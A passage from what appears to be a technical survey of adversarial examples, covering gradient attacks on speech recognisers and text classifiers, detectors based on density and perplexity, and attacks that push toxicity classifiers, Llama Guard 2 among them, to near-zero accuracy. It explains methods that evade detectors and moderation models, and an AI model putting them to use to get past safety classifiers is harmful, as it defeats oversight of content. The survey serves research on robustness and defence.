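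A fairer comparison for these regions than natural images is the set of all images that people would call cats. That set also extends in all 3,072 directions, because people recognise a cat under a little static of any kind. The same is true of the class regions of any classifier that withstands small perturbations, because it must accept a full-dimensional ball around each image. A fragile network differs in how far its regions spread and how close they come to images of other classes, which the participation ratio measures only indirectly.

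The finding itself fits well with the low-density account, because natural images occupy a tiny part of each class region and training has done little to limit the rest. Salvatore and colleagues say their explanation also allows for errors on the data manifold, which the low-density account does not cover.

Transfer is harder to explain with oversized class regions. If the regions for every class nearly fill the input space, each image has a wrong class close by in every network, but the shortest path to it could differ between networks. Nakkiran's attack shows that some directions fool one network but rarely transfer, since it fooled one network 98.6% of the time and produced the same error in another only 0.8% of the time. Oversized regions would explain shared errors only if the regions of different networks overlapped near natural images, and high dimension alone does not imply that they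 do.

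## Attacks on speech and audio classifiers

A sound recording, like an image, is a list of numbers, so the same gradient attacks apply to it. Speech systems usually take 16,000 samples a second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. A five-second clip therefore has 80,000 values, 26 times as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph.

Many systems first convert the recording into a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency in each short stretch of time. DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that researchers have often attacked, uses a variant called the mel-frequency cepstrum, with 50 frames per second. An attacker could alter the spectrogram directly, but would then have to find a recording that produces it. The attacker can instead treat the conversion as the network's first layer and use the chain rule to carry the gradient back to the audio samples.

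The loss is different too. An image classifier gives one set of class scores, whereas a recogniser has to produce a whole sentence, and its training data do not mark where each letter begins. For every frame, DeepSpeech outputs a probability for each letter, for a space and for a "blank". Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks gives the phrase. With three frames, five sequences produce "ab": aab, abb, ab–, a–b and –ab, where the dash is the blank. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss adds up the probabilities of all the sequences $\pi$ that reduce to a phrase $p$:

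$$L(x,p) = -\log \sum_{\pi \to p}\ \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i},$$

where $f(x)^i_c$ is the probability of character $c$ in frame $i$. This loss has a gradient for any phrase, so an attacker can push a recording towards whatever transcript they choose.

### Forcing a chosen transcript

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did this to DeepSpeech. They measured the size of a perturbation in decibels, relative to the recording:

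$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}.$$

This measure is the $L_\infty$ norm on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. Later studies mostly use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares $L_2$ norms and has the opposite sign. At a ratio of 30 dB, the perturbation's $L_2$ norm is 3.2% of the recording's. For comparison, changing every value of a mid-grey image by eight brightness steps gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 24 dB.

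The attack resembles their earlier one on images. For a target phrase $t$, it solves

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau,$$

lowers the limit $\tau$ whenever it succeeds, and stops when it can no longer find a solution. Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, and chose ten wrong phrases for each. The attack produced the exact phrase every time, at an average of −31 dB, or 2.8% of the recording's peak. That is roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. Each example took about an hour of computing.

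The CTC loss keeps falling as characters that are already correct become more probable. A loss that ignores each character once it has the highest score reduced the average distortion to −38 dB. These examples were reliable only against the simplest decoder, which picks the most probable character in each frame. Erasing speech was easier than replacing it and required distortion below −45 dB. Making classical music transcribe as speech required distortion of about −20 dB.

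### Masking instead of a norm

Listeners could often hear these perturbations, although they were small. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) explain that $L_p$ norms are a poor guide to audibility because the ear responds to energy, not to the change in each sample. Audibility also depends on what else is playing, because a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking.

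Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used masking in place of a norm budget. For each short window of the original recording, they computed a threshold $\theta_x(k)$, the level below which a listener would not notice an added sound at frequency $k$. Their attack penalises only the part of the perturbation's power $p_\delta(k)$ that exceeds the threshold, averaged over $K$ frequencies:

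$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_k \max\{p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\ 0\}.$$

Minimising this penalty from the start proved difficult, so the attack has two stages. The first finds a small perturbation that produces the target sentence. The second drops the limit on sample values and moves the perturbation's energy under the threshold.

The attack succeeded on all 1,000 audiobook clips tested against a recogniser called Lingvo. In a listening test, people reported noise in 19% of the original clips, 23% of the clips made with the masked attack and 66% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When they heard an original next to its masked version, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the changes were hard to hear but not inaudible.

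In audio, an imperceptible perturbation need not have a small norm, because a loud passage can hide a perturbation that would be obvious in a quiet one.

Neither attack worked after playback in simulated rooms, where echoes alter the samples. Optimising over many random rooms raised the success rate to over 60%. Adding masking lowered it to about 50%, and listeners heard noise in 83% of those clips.

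### Why one step was not enough

Carlini and Wagner could not make DeepSpeech output chosen transcripts with FGSM. They measured the loss along the FGSM direction and along the line to an adversarial example they had already found. The loss fell faster along the FGSM direction at first, but it soon levelled off, and the model never output the target phrase. They attribute this to the nonlinearity of the spectrogram stage and of DeepSpeech's recurrent layers, which process frames in sequence, and call it preliminary evidence that the linear explanation of adversarial examples does not hold for audio.

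The comparison with images is not quite fair, though, because most FGSM results on images count any wrong label as a success, whereas an attack targeting a chosen sentence must produce the right character in dozens of frames at once. FGSM did cause DeepSpeech to make errors when no particular output was required, although iterative attacks did so with less distortion.

FGSM also works well on sound classifiers that give one label per clip. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks and Characterization of Adversarial Subspace*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) trained a convolutional network that recognised environmental sounds with about 74% accuracy. FGSM cut this to 3%, lower than any of their five other attacks did, though some of those made smaller changes. They altered the spectrograms directly, so the gradient did not have to pass through the conversion from sound to spectrogram.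 Their result shows that one step can be enough for audio, but not whether FGSM failed on DeepSpeech because of the spectrogram stage or because of the sentence-long target.

### Current speech models

Many current speech classifiers start from a large network that has learned from unlabelled speech, such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM. Engineers freeze this network and train a small classifier on a weighted mixture of its layers. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, attacked such classifiers at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB and counted a clip as correct only if four different attacks all failed. For the large version of wav2vec 2.0, accuracies were:

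| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Robust training, no attack | Robust training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting keywords | 95.2% | 5.5% | 92.3% | 67.4% |
| Classifying spoken requests | 94.1% | 2.7% | 91.6% | 66.7% |
| Identifying the speaker | 87.6% | 0.5% | 83.6% | 37.7% |
| Recognising emotion | 67.5% | 0.8% | 64.0% | 29.6% |

HuBERT and WavLM were about as fragile. The final classifier is linear, so its prediction cannot change if an attack moves the mixture of layers by less than the distance to the nearest boundary. Robust training first teaches the large network to keep all its layers steady under attack, which cut the average movement by 82% and raised accuracy under attack by 44 percentage points. Moving the boundaries further from the training examples added another four points. Steadiness alone is not enough, since one variant cut the movement by 93%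 but lost 21 points of accuracy on unaltered speech and gained only 13.5 points under attack.

Xie and colleagues attacked wav2vec 2.0 during live speech, where the attacker cannot know what the speaker will say next. Their system transcribes the first few seconds, uses a language model to guess the continuation, and generates a three-second perturbation in about 0.6 seconds. At 20 dB, this raised the word error rate from 2% to 35.6%. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The system also beat a PGD attack that had the whole recording. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the PGD attack was probably far from optimal.

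Attackers can stop Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, from transcribing almost any recording by adding the same short snippet of sound to the start. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) made such snippets harder to hear and suggested a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, as a defence. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack of this kind on a small version of Whisper and measured a word error rate of 99.5%. A low-pass filter, which the attack was not designed to overcome, reduced the rate to 7.5%, close to the 6.5% for filtered speech with no attack.

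### Is attacked speech improbable as speech?

Evidence that attacks move inputs into low-density regions is much more limited for recordings than for images. Image researchers have measured likelihoods with separate generative models and built datasets with a known manifold. The main tests for speech instead examine the recogniser's own transcripts, output probabilities and hidden layers.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, test for attacks by transcribing the first part of a clip on its own and comparing the result with the matching part of the full clip's transcript. In natural speech the two should nearly match. One clip was transcribed as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half alone as "then good bye said the raps". After an attack, the full transcript was "hey google please cancel my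 medical appointment", but the first half alone gave "he goes cancer". Using the first half of each clip, the test had an AUC of about 93% on each of two speech collections. Yang and colleagues left out one-second voice commands because they are too short for the test.

They also tried to evade the detector by attacking the whole clip and its first part together. If the detector cut the clip where the attacker expected, its AUC fell to 61%, but random cuts kept it between 79% and 89%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports a more successful attack of this kind, which optimises for three cut points at once and aims each partial transcript at the opening letters of the target phrase. It fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time, and raised the median $L_\infty$ distortion only from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale, or by 1 dB. The mismatched transcripts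 were therefore a side effect of how the first attacks worked. They are also weak evidence about a clip's density under the data distribution, since a perturbation tuned to a whole clip may well fail on half of it even if the sound is ordinary.

*DistriBlock*, by Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), detects attacks from the recogniser's output probabilities, for example from their uncertainty in each frame. Its average AUC was 99% for distinguishing attacks from clean speech and 97% for distinguishing them from noisy speech. Across seven recognisers, evading the detector raised the average perturbation from 43 dB below the speech to 13 dB below, about 30 times the amplitude, though a better attack might need less. The result fits attacks that stop as soon as the target characters become the most probable, while others are still nearly as probable. However, a recogniser can also be uncertain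 about natural speech that is mumbled.

Measurements in the hidden layers are closer to estimates of density. On Esmaeilpour and colleagues' environmental sounds, kernel density detected adversarial examples with an AUC between 61% and 88% across the six attacks on the neural network, and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) with an AUC between 75% and 95%. Both ranges are somewhat lower than those Ma and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, though the networks and some of the attacks differed.

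Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, knew of no earlier study of LID in models like wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. They compared attacks with natural interference at the same signal-to-noise ratio. At 20 dB, average LID and word error rate rose by:

| Change to the recording | WavLM, LID | WavLM, word errors | wav2vec 2.0, LID | wav2vec 2.0, word errors |
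|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD against the last hidden layer | 6.7 | 47 points | 2.7 | 51 points |
| PGD against the transcript | 3.4 | 20 points | 1.4 | 5 points |
| A second speaker | 1.5 | 10 points | 2.7 | 10 points |
| Babble of voices | 0.9 | 1 point | 1.4 | 1 point |
| Gaussian noise | 1.1 | 1 point | 1.0 | 1 point |

In WavLM, the attacks clearly raised LID the most. In wav2vec 2.0, a second speaker raised LID as much as the stronger attack did but caused only a fifth as many additional errors. A classifier that used the LID of all 12 layers separated attacks from natural interference with an AUC between 78% and 100%. It generally did worse on quieter attacks.

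Each frame's neighbours came from recordings with the same kind of change, so a higher average LID means that attacked frames vary in more directions among themselves. It does not show that attacked speech has moved away from natural speech. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, took the neighbours of attacked images from natural images.

Scoring attacked recordings with a generative model of speech would be a more direct test, but the scores might be misleading. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and Svendsen (2026) found that speech-synthesis models can assign high likelihoods to samples unlike their training data, as image models do with photos of house numbers.

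Liao and colleagues' own attack may be a counterexample to the low-density account. They convert a recording into the features that WavLM computes, change those features by up to 10% of their length, and use a vocoder, a network that turns features into sound, to build a new recording. This is the audio counterpart of attacking an image through a generator. They optimised it only against the undefended Whisper-small and then tested the same recordings on defended versions. One defence was AudioPure, the diffusion-based purifier from *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023). The word error rates were:

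| Recogniser | No attack | PGD on the samples | Vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 4.8% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| With AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 70.9% |
| With adversarial training | 5.7% | 8.7% | 71.3% |

Purification removed nearly all the damage from PGD, as expected if PGD adds something that natural speech lacks. It barely affected the vocoder attack, perhaps because those recordings already resemble speech. But the altered features may not match anything a person could say, so the vocoder's output could be improbable too. The attack may also have blurred the words. The error rate stayed near 70% with or without these defences, as it would if the speech had become hard for anyone to understand. In that case, many of the errors would not be adversarial.

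## Attacks on text classifiers

An attack on an image or a recording changes many numbers slightly, but an attacker can't change a word this way. "Good" can become "nice" or "goof", but no word lies a small fraction of the way to either. A classifier converts each token (a character, a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But the attacker has to supply text, and even a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens provides only scattered points in a space of hundreds of dimensions, so a short step along the gradient almost always ends where there is no token.

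### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose among real swaps instead. They write the token at each position as a one-hot vector $x$, which has a 1 in that token's entry and 0 everywhere else. Looking up the token's embedding is then the same as computing $e = \sum_k x_k e_k$, where $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $e$, the chain rule gives $\partial L/\partial x_k = g \cdot e_k$. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ lowers $x_a$ from 1 to 0 and raises $x_b$ from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

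$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a} = g \cdot (e_b - e_a).$$

One gradient computation scores every possible swap at every position. For a 200-character news item and a 70-symbol alphabet, this replaces nearly 14,000 runs of the classifier. To make several changes, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one and keeps the ten most promising sequences of changes.

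FGSM relies on the same linear approximation, but an FGSM attacker can shorten the step until the approximation holds. The length of a swap is fixed by the two embeddings. Suppose an attacker may replace "good" in a film review with "nice" or "superb". Let $u$ and $v$ be the coordinates of the word's embedding, measured from "good", and let the correct class lead by

$$m(u,v) = 0.4 - 2u - v + u^2.$$

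The attacker wants to make $m$ negative. At "good", the gradient of $m$ is $(-2, -1)$, which gives these estimates:

| Word | Embedding | Estimated change in $m$ | Actual change | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0, 0) | – | – | 0.40 |
| nice | (0.5, 0.1) | −1.10 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| superb | (3, 0) | −6.00 | +3.00 | 3.40 |

The estimate for "nice" is fairly accurate, and that swap would fool the classifier. The estimate for "superb" is far more favorable to the attacker, but that swap would strengthen the correct answer. The estimate is wrong because the $u^2$ term, which is small near "good", is large at a distance of 3. An attacker can catch such mistakes by running the classifier on the few swaps with the best estimates.

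An ordinary gradient step of length 0.2 moves the embedding of "good" to about (0.18, 0.09), where the margin is −0.02 and the classifier would be wrong. But no word has that embedding, and the nearest word is still "good".

### Misspellings and whole words

Ebrahimi and colleagues first used HotFlip to attack a character-level classifier that sorts news items from AG News into four topics. The attack succeeded on 98% of the items. In one, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. People still understood the altered items, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

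These examples contained non-words because the attack allowed a change only if the resulting word was not in the vocabulary. The classifier builds a representation of each word from its characters, and one wrong character can change that representation a lot. When "local" was changed to "loral", the closest words included "moral" and "coral", but "local" was not among the nearest five.

Whole-word swaps were much less successful. To preserve the meaning, the attack could replace a word only with one that had a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and it could not replace common function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one negative review, the attack changed "good" to "terrific" in a remark about the movie's name.

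Training against perturbed embeddings gives only limited protection, probably because most of those perturbations correspond to no text. In the character experiment, it reduced HotFlip's success rate from 98% to 87%, whereas training on real character swaps reduced it to 69%. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, found a larger gap between the two methods for whole-word substitutions. Under their attack, an ordinary sentiment classifier was 6% accurate, and one trained against PGD on the embeddings was 10% accurate. Training on real substitutions from their own attack raised accuracy under attack to 51%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 93% to 80%.

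### Searching over probabilities

Another way to use gradients is to make the choice of token continuous. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give every token in the vocabulary an adjustable probability at every position. If $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$, the classifier receives the weighted average

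$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, e_j.$$

This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient descent can adjust them. An average of many embeddings would again match no real token, however. The attack therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores behind the probabilities and then sharpens the result, so that most of the weight falls on one token at a time. The quantity it minimises, averaged over this noise, is

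$$\ell(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde\pi),$$

where $\tilde\pi$ stands for the noisy, sharpened probabilities. The first term is the margin by which the correct class leads. The second is the fluency term: it is large when a language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it, finds the text improbable. The third penalises changes in meaning. At the end, the attacker draws up to 100 real texts from the optimised probabilities and stops at the first one that the classifier gets wrong.

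The attack, called GBDA, reduced the accuracy of classifiers based on the language model BERT from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB film reviews. It also worked when the probabilities were optimised against GPT-2 instead. Texts drawn from those probabilities, with up to 1,000 attempts per item, reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 8.8%.

Some of these successes may not be adversarial examples, because changing a word can also change the correct answer. In one test, the classifier had to decide whether a second statement followed from a first, which said that pesticide concentrations should not exceed certain official values. The second statement originally said that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration, which contradicts the first. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the classifier's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably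 correct for the new statement.

### Perplexity as a measure of density

Text is discrete, so each text has a probability, and there is no need to divide by a volume as there is for images. A language model computes the probability by multiplying its predictions for the successive tokens. Researchers usually report perplexity, which adjusts for length:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

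A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a uniform choice among 100 tokens. The probability of a text with $n$ tokens is $\mathrm{PPL}^{-n}$, so doubling the perplexity of a 20-token sentence makes the sentence about a million times less probable.

Perplexity is a poor measure of whether the meaning has changed. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. The paper therefore warns against using perplexity to judge whether a change is noticeable. The scores are reasonable as a measure of probability, since the typo is rarer than either correct sentence, just as a photograph with random noise is less probable than a clean one.

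Perplexity can also obscure an odd word in a long text. If an attacker replaces one word in a 160-word review with a word a thousand times less likely, and the probabilities of the other words stay the same, the perplexity rises by only about 4%.

### What fluency costs the attacker

Optimising tokens without a fluency constraint tends to produce improbable strings. When Guo and colleagues switched off their fluency term, their attack altered a news item about "accession talks" with Turkey so that it mentioned "accessrage negotiations". With the term on, the altered item contained only real words but referred to talks with Barcelona.

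Hou and colleagues designed TextGrad to combine gradients with fluency more efficiently. A masked language model, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, first proposes replacements for each word. PGD then adjusts two sets of probabilities, one for which positions to change and one for which replacements to use, with a penalty on replacements that fit their context badly. The attack loss drops to zero once the label changes, and from then on the search can concentrate on fluency. Finally, the attack draws 20 texts and keeps the successful one with the lowest perplexity. These are the results for a BERT sentiment classifier on short film reviews, where most of the attacks could change up to a quarter of the words:

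| Attack | Uses gradients | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (synonyms) | No | 82.8% | 431 |
| Greedy search, TextGrad's candidates | No | 87.8% | 428 |
| GBDA | Yes | 85.7% | 314 |
| HotFlip, TextGrad's candidates | Yes | 56.1% | 278 |
| TextGrad | Yes | 93.5% | 266 |

The three gradient attacks produced more probable text than the two that only queried the classifier, so using gradients does not by itself make text improbable. TextGrad succeeded more often than a greedy search over the same candidates, and its perplexity was almost 40% lower, so greater fluency did not require a lower success rate. The two methods also search differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the fluency penalty. The perplexity results leave out the unaltered reviews, so they rank the attacks without measuring how much any of them raised perplexity.

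A strict constraint on meaning may cause a larger drop in an attack's success rate. Hou and colleagues ran GBDA on AG News with the similarity penalty at the highest value its designers had tried. They measured a success rate of 70%, whereas the accuracies in the original paper imply about 97%.

### Synonyms that keep the meaning

If adversarial examples have to be improbable, an attack limited to fluent substitutions that preserve meaning should fail. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) came close to testing this in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They studied TextFooler, which swaps words for supposed synonyms until the classifier's label changes. Many of its swaps were not synonyms. In one review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When people rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, the average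 scores were between 3.1 and 3.4 out of 5, close to "not sure".

Morris and colleagues then required swapped words and whole sentences to be much more similar to the originals, and used a grammar checker to reject any change that introduced an error. The scores for meaning rose to about 4. People's accuracy at telling altered reviews from real ones fell from 69% to 59% (guessing would give 50%). The attack's success rate across five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

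Removing one rule at a time showed which of them had stopped the attack. The table gives success rates against BERT sentiment classifiers:

| Rules in force | Yelp | IMDB | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| No grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% |
| No sentence similarity | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% |
| No word similarity | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% |

The grammar check, the rule closest to a fluency requirement, made almost no difference once the other rules applied. Most of the drop came from requiring replacement words to be similar to the originals, which leaves the attacker far fewer options and excludes many swaps that change the correct answer. The drop is therefore not evidence that errors need improbable text.

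The surviving examples suggest that they do not. Changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a review that recommends buying the soundtrack instead made BERT classify the review as positive. A critic might easily write the altered sentence, so the mistake resembles the on-manifold errors of image classifiers.

### Detecting attacked text

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, compared two estimates of density on the same attacks. One was GPT-2 perplexity. The other used the features in the classifier's last layer, much like kernel density detection on images. They reduced the features to 100 dimensions, fitted a Gaussian to each class while ignoring outliers, and flagged texts with a low likelihood. The AUCs for BERT were:

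| Attack | IMDB, perplexity | IMDB, features | AG News, perplexity | AG News, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 76.9% | 97.7% | 91.0% | 96.9% |
| PWWS (synonyms) | 71.7% | 95.2% | 89.5% | 95.4% |
| BAE (words that BERT proposes) | 67.3% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 96.9% |
| TextFooler, tightened rules | 67.9% | 98.7% | 73.3% | 97.5% |

None of these attacks uses gradients, but they show where successful substitutions end up relative to the data distribution. Perplexity became worse at detecting the attacks as they got subtler, while the feature estimate worked equally well throughout. Many of the subtler texts must therefore have been about as probable as ordinary reviews, even though they produced unusual features inside the classifier. But natural reviews vary a lot in perplexity, so each attacked review could still be less probable than its original.

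Yoo and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the detector. When TextFooler continued past the decision boundary on IMDB, until the features looked more like those of the wrong class, the feature detector's AUC fell from 97.7% to 94.7%, while the AUC for perplexity rose slightly. An attacker with full access could evade the feature detector, but the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and higher perplexity.

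In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) tested the off-manifold claim more directly. They trained a generative model on the embeddings of whole natural texts and measured how far a new text's embedding lay from the closest one the model could produce. On IMDB, attacked reviews were clearly further away than natural ones. Reviews with the same share of words randomly replaced by synonyms were about as close as natural ones, so substitution alone does not explain the distance.

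Nguyen and Luu take this as evidence that attacked text leaves the manifold. But they measured distance in the same embedding that the classifier uses for its decision, and they assume that natural embeddings form separate clusters. If the classes lie in different clusters, the boundary runs through the gap between them, and any text altered just enough to change the label will land in that gap. An ordinary review with mixed opinions might land there too. The random substitutions stayed near the clusters, but they had not been chosen to change the label.

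Their defence replaces each embedding with the closest one a generator can produce, then classifies the replacement. On IMDB, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 2.3% to 44.2% and left accuracy on unaltered reviews at 92%. The generator had to model the manifold as separate clusters. When it could produce only one connected region, accuracy under another attack, BERT-Attack, was 4.3% instead of 33.7%, probably because such a generator also fills the gaps between clusters. The tests used three standard attacks, none of them designed to overcome the replacement step, so the defence may be weaker than these results suggest.

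Recent detectors use language models to look for words that do not fit. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a masked language model learns the manifold of normal text and will therefore respond differently to attacked text. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a network trained to spot words that another network has swapped in. Their detector masks the most suspicious words and flags the text if the classifier's confidence then changes sharply. They report better detection than earlier methods against four word-level attacks, and describe perplexity as unreliable when attacks preserve the meaning. Looking at single words avoids the averaging that hides an odd word in a long text. But the decision depends on how much the classifier relies on those words, so a detection does not show that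 the whole text is improbable.

### One attention head in a toxicity classifier

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) report in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* that attacks can also reduce the accuracy of leading toxicity classifiers to nearly zero. They looked for the cause in the networks' attention heads, which pass information between words. For a classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, switching off a single head raised accuracy under attack by up to 70.4 percentage points on the Jigsaw dataset. For Llama Guard 2, a much larger moderation model, the gain was 37.3 points on the ToxiGen dataset. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most 0.6 points.

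On Jigsaw, this worked at least as well as adversarial training. On ToxiGen, adding more varied training data worked better, which Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute to classifiers that spread the task over many heads rather than a few. Vulnerability also varied with the minority group mentioned in the text. Switching off one head removed many of the errors even though the attacked text remained just as improbable, which suggests that improbable input is not enough to cause them.
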